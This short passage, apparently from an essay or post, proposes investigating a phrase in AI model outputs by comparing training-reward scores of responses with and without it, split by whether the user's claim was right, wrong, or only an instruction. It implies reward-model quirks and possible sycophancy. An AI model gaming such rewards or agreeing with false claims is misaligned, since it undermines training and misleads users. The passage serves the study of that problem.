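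Anthropic could investigate the phrase much as OpenAI investigated "goblin", by comparing the scores of training responses with and without the phrase to the same request. It would help to separate requests in which the user made a correct claim, made a wrong one, or only gave an instruction such as "Yes please".
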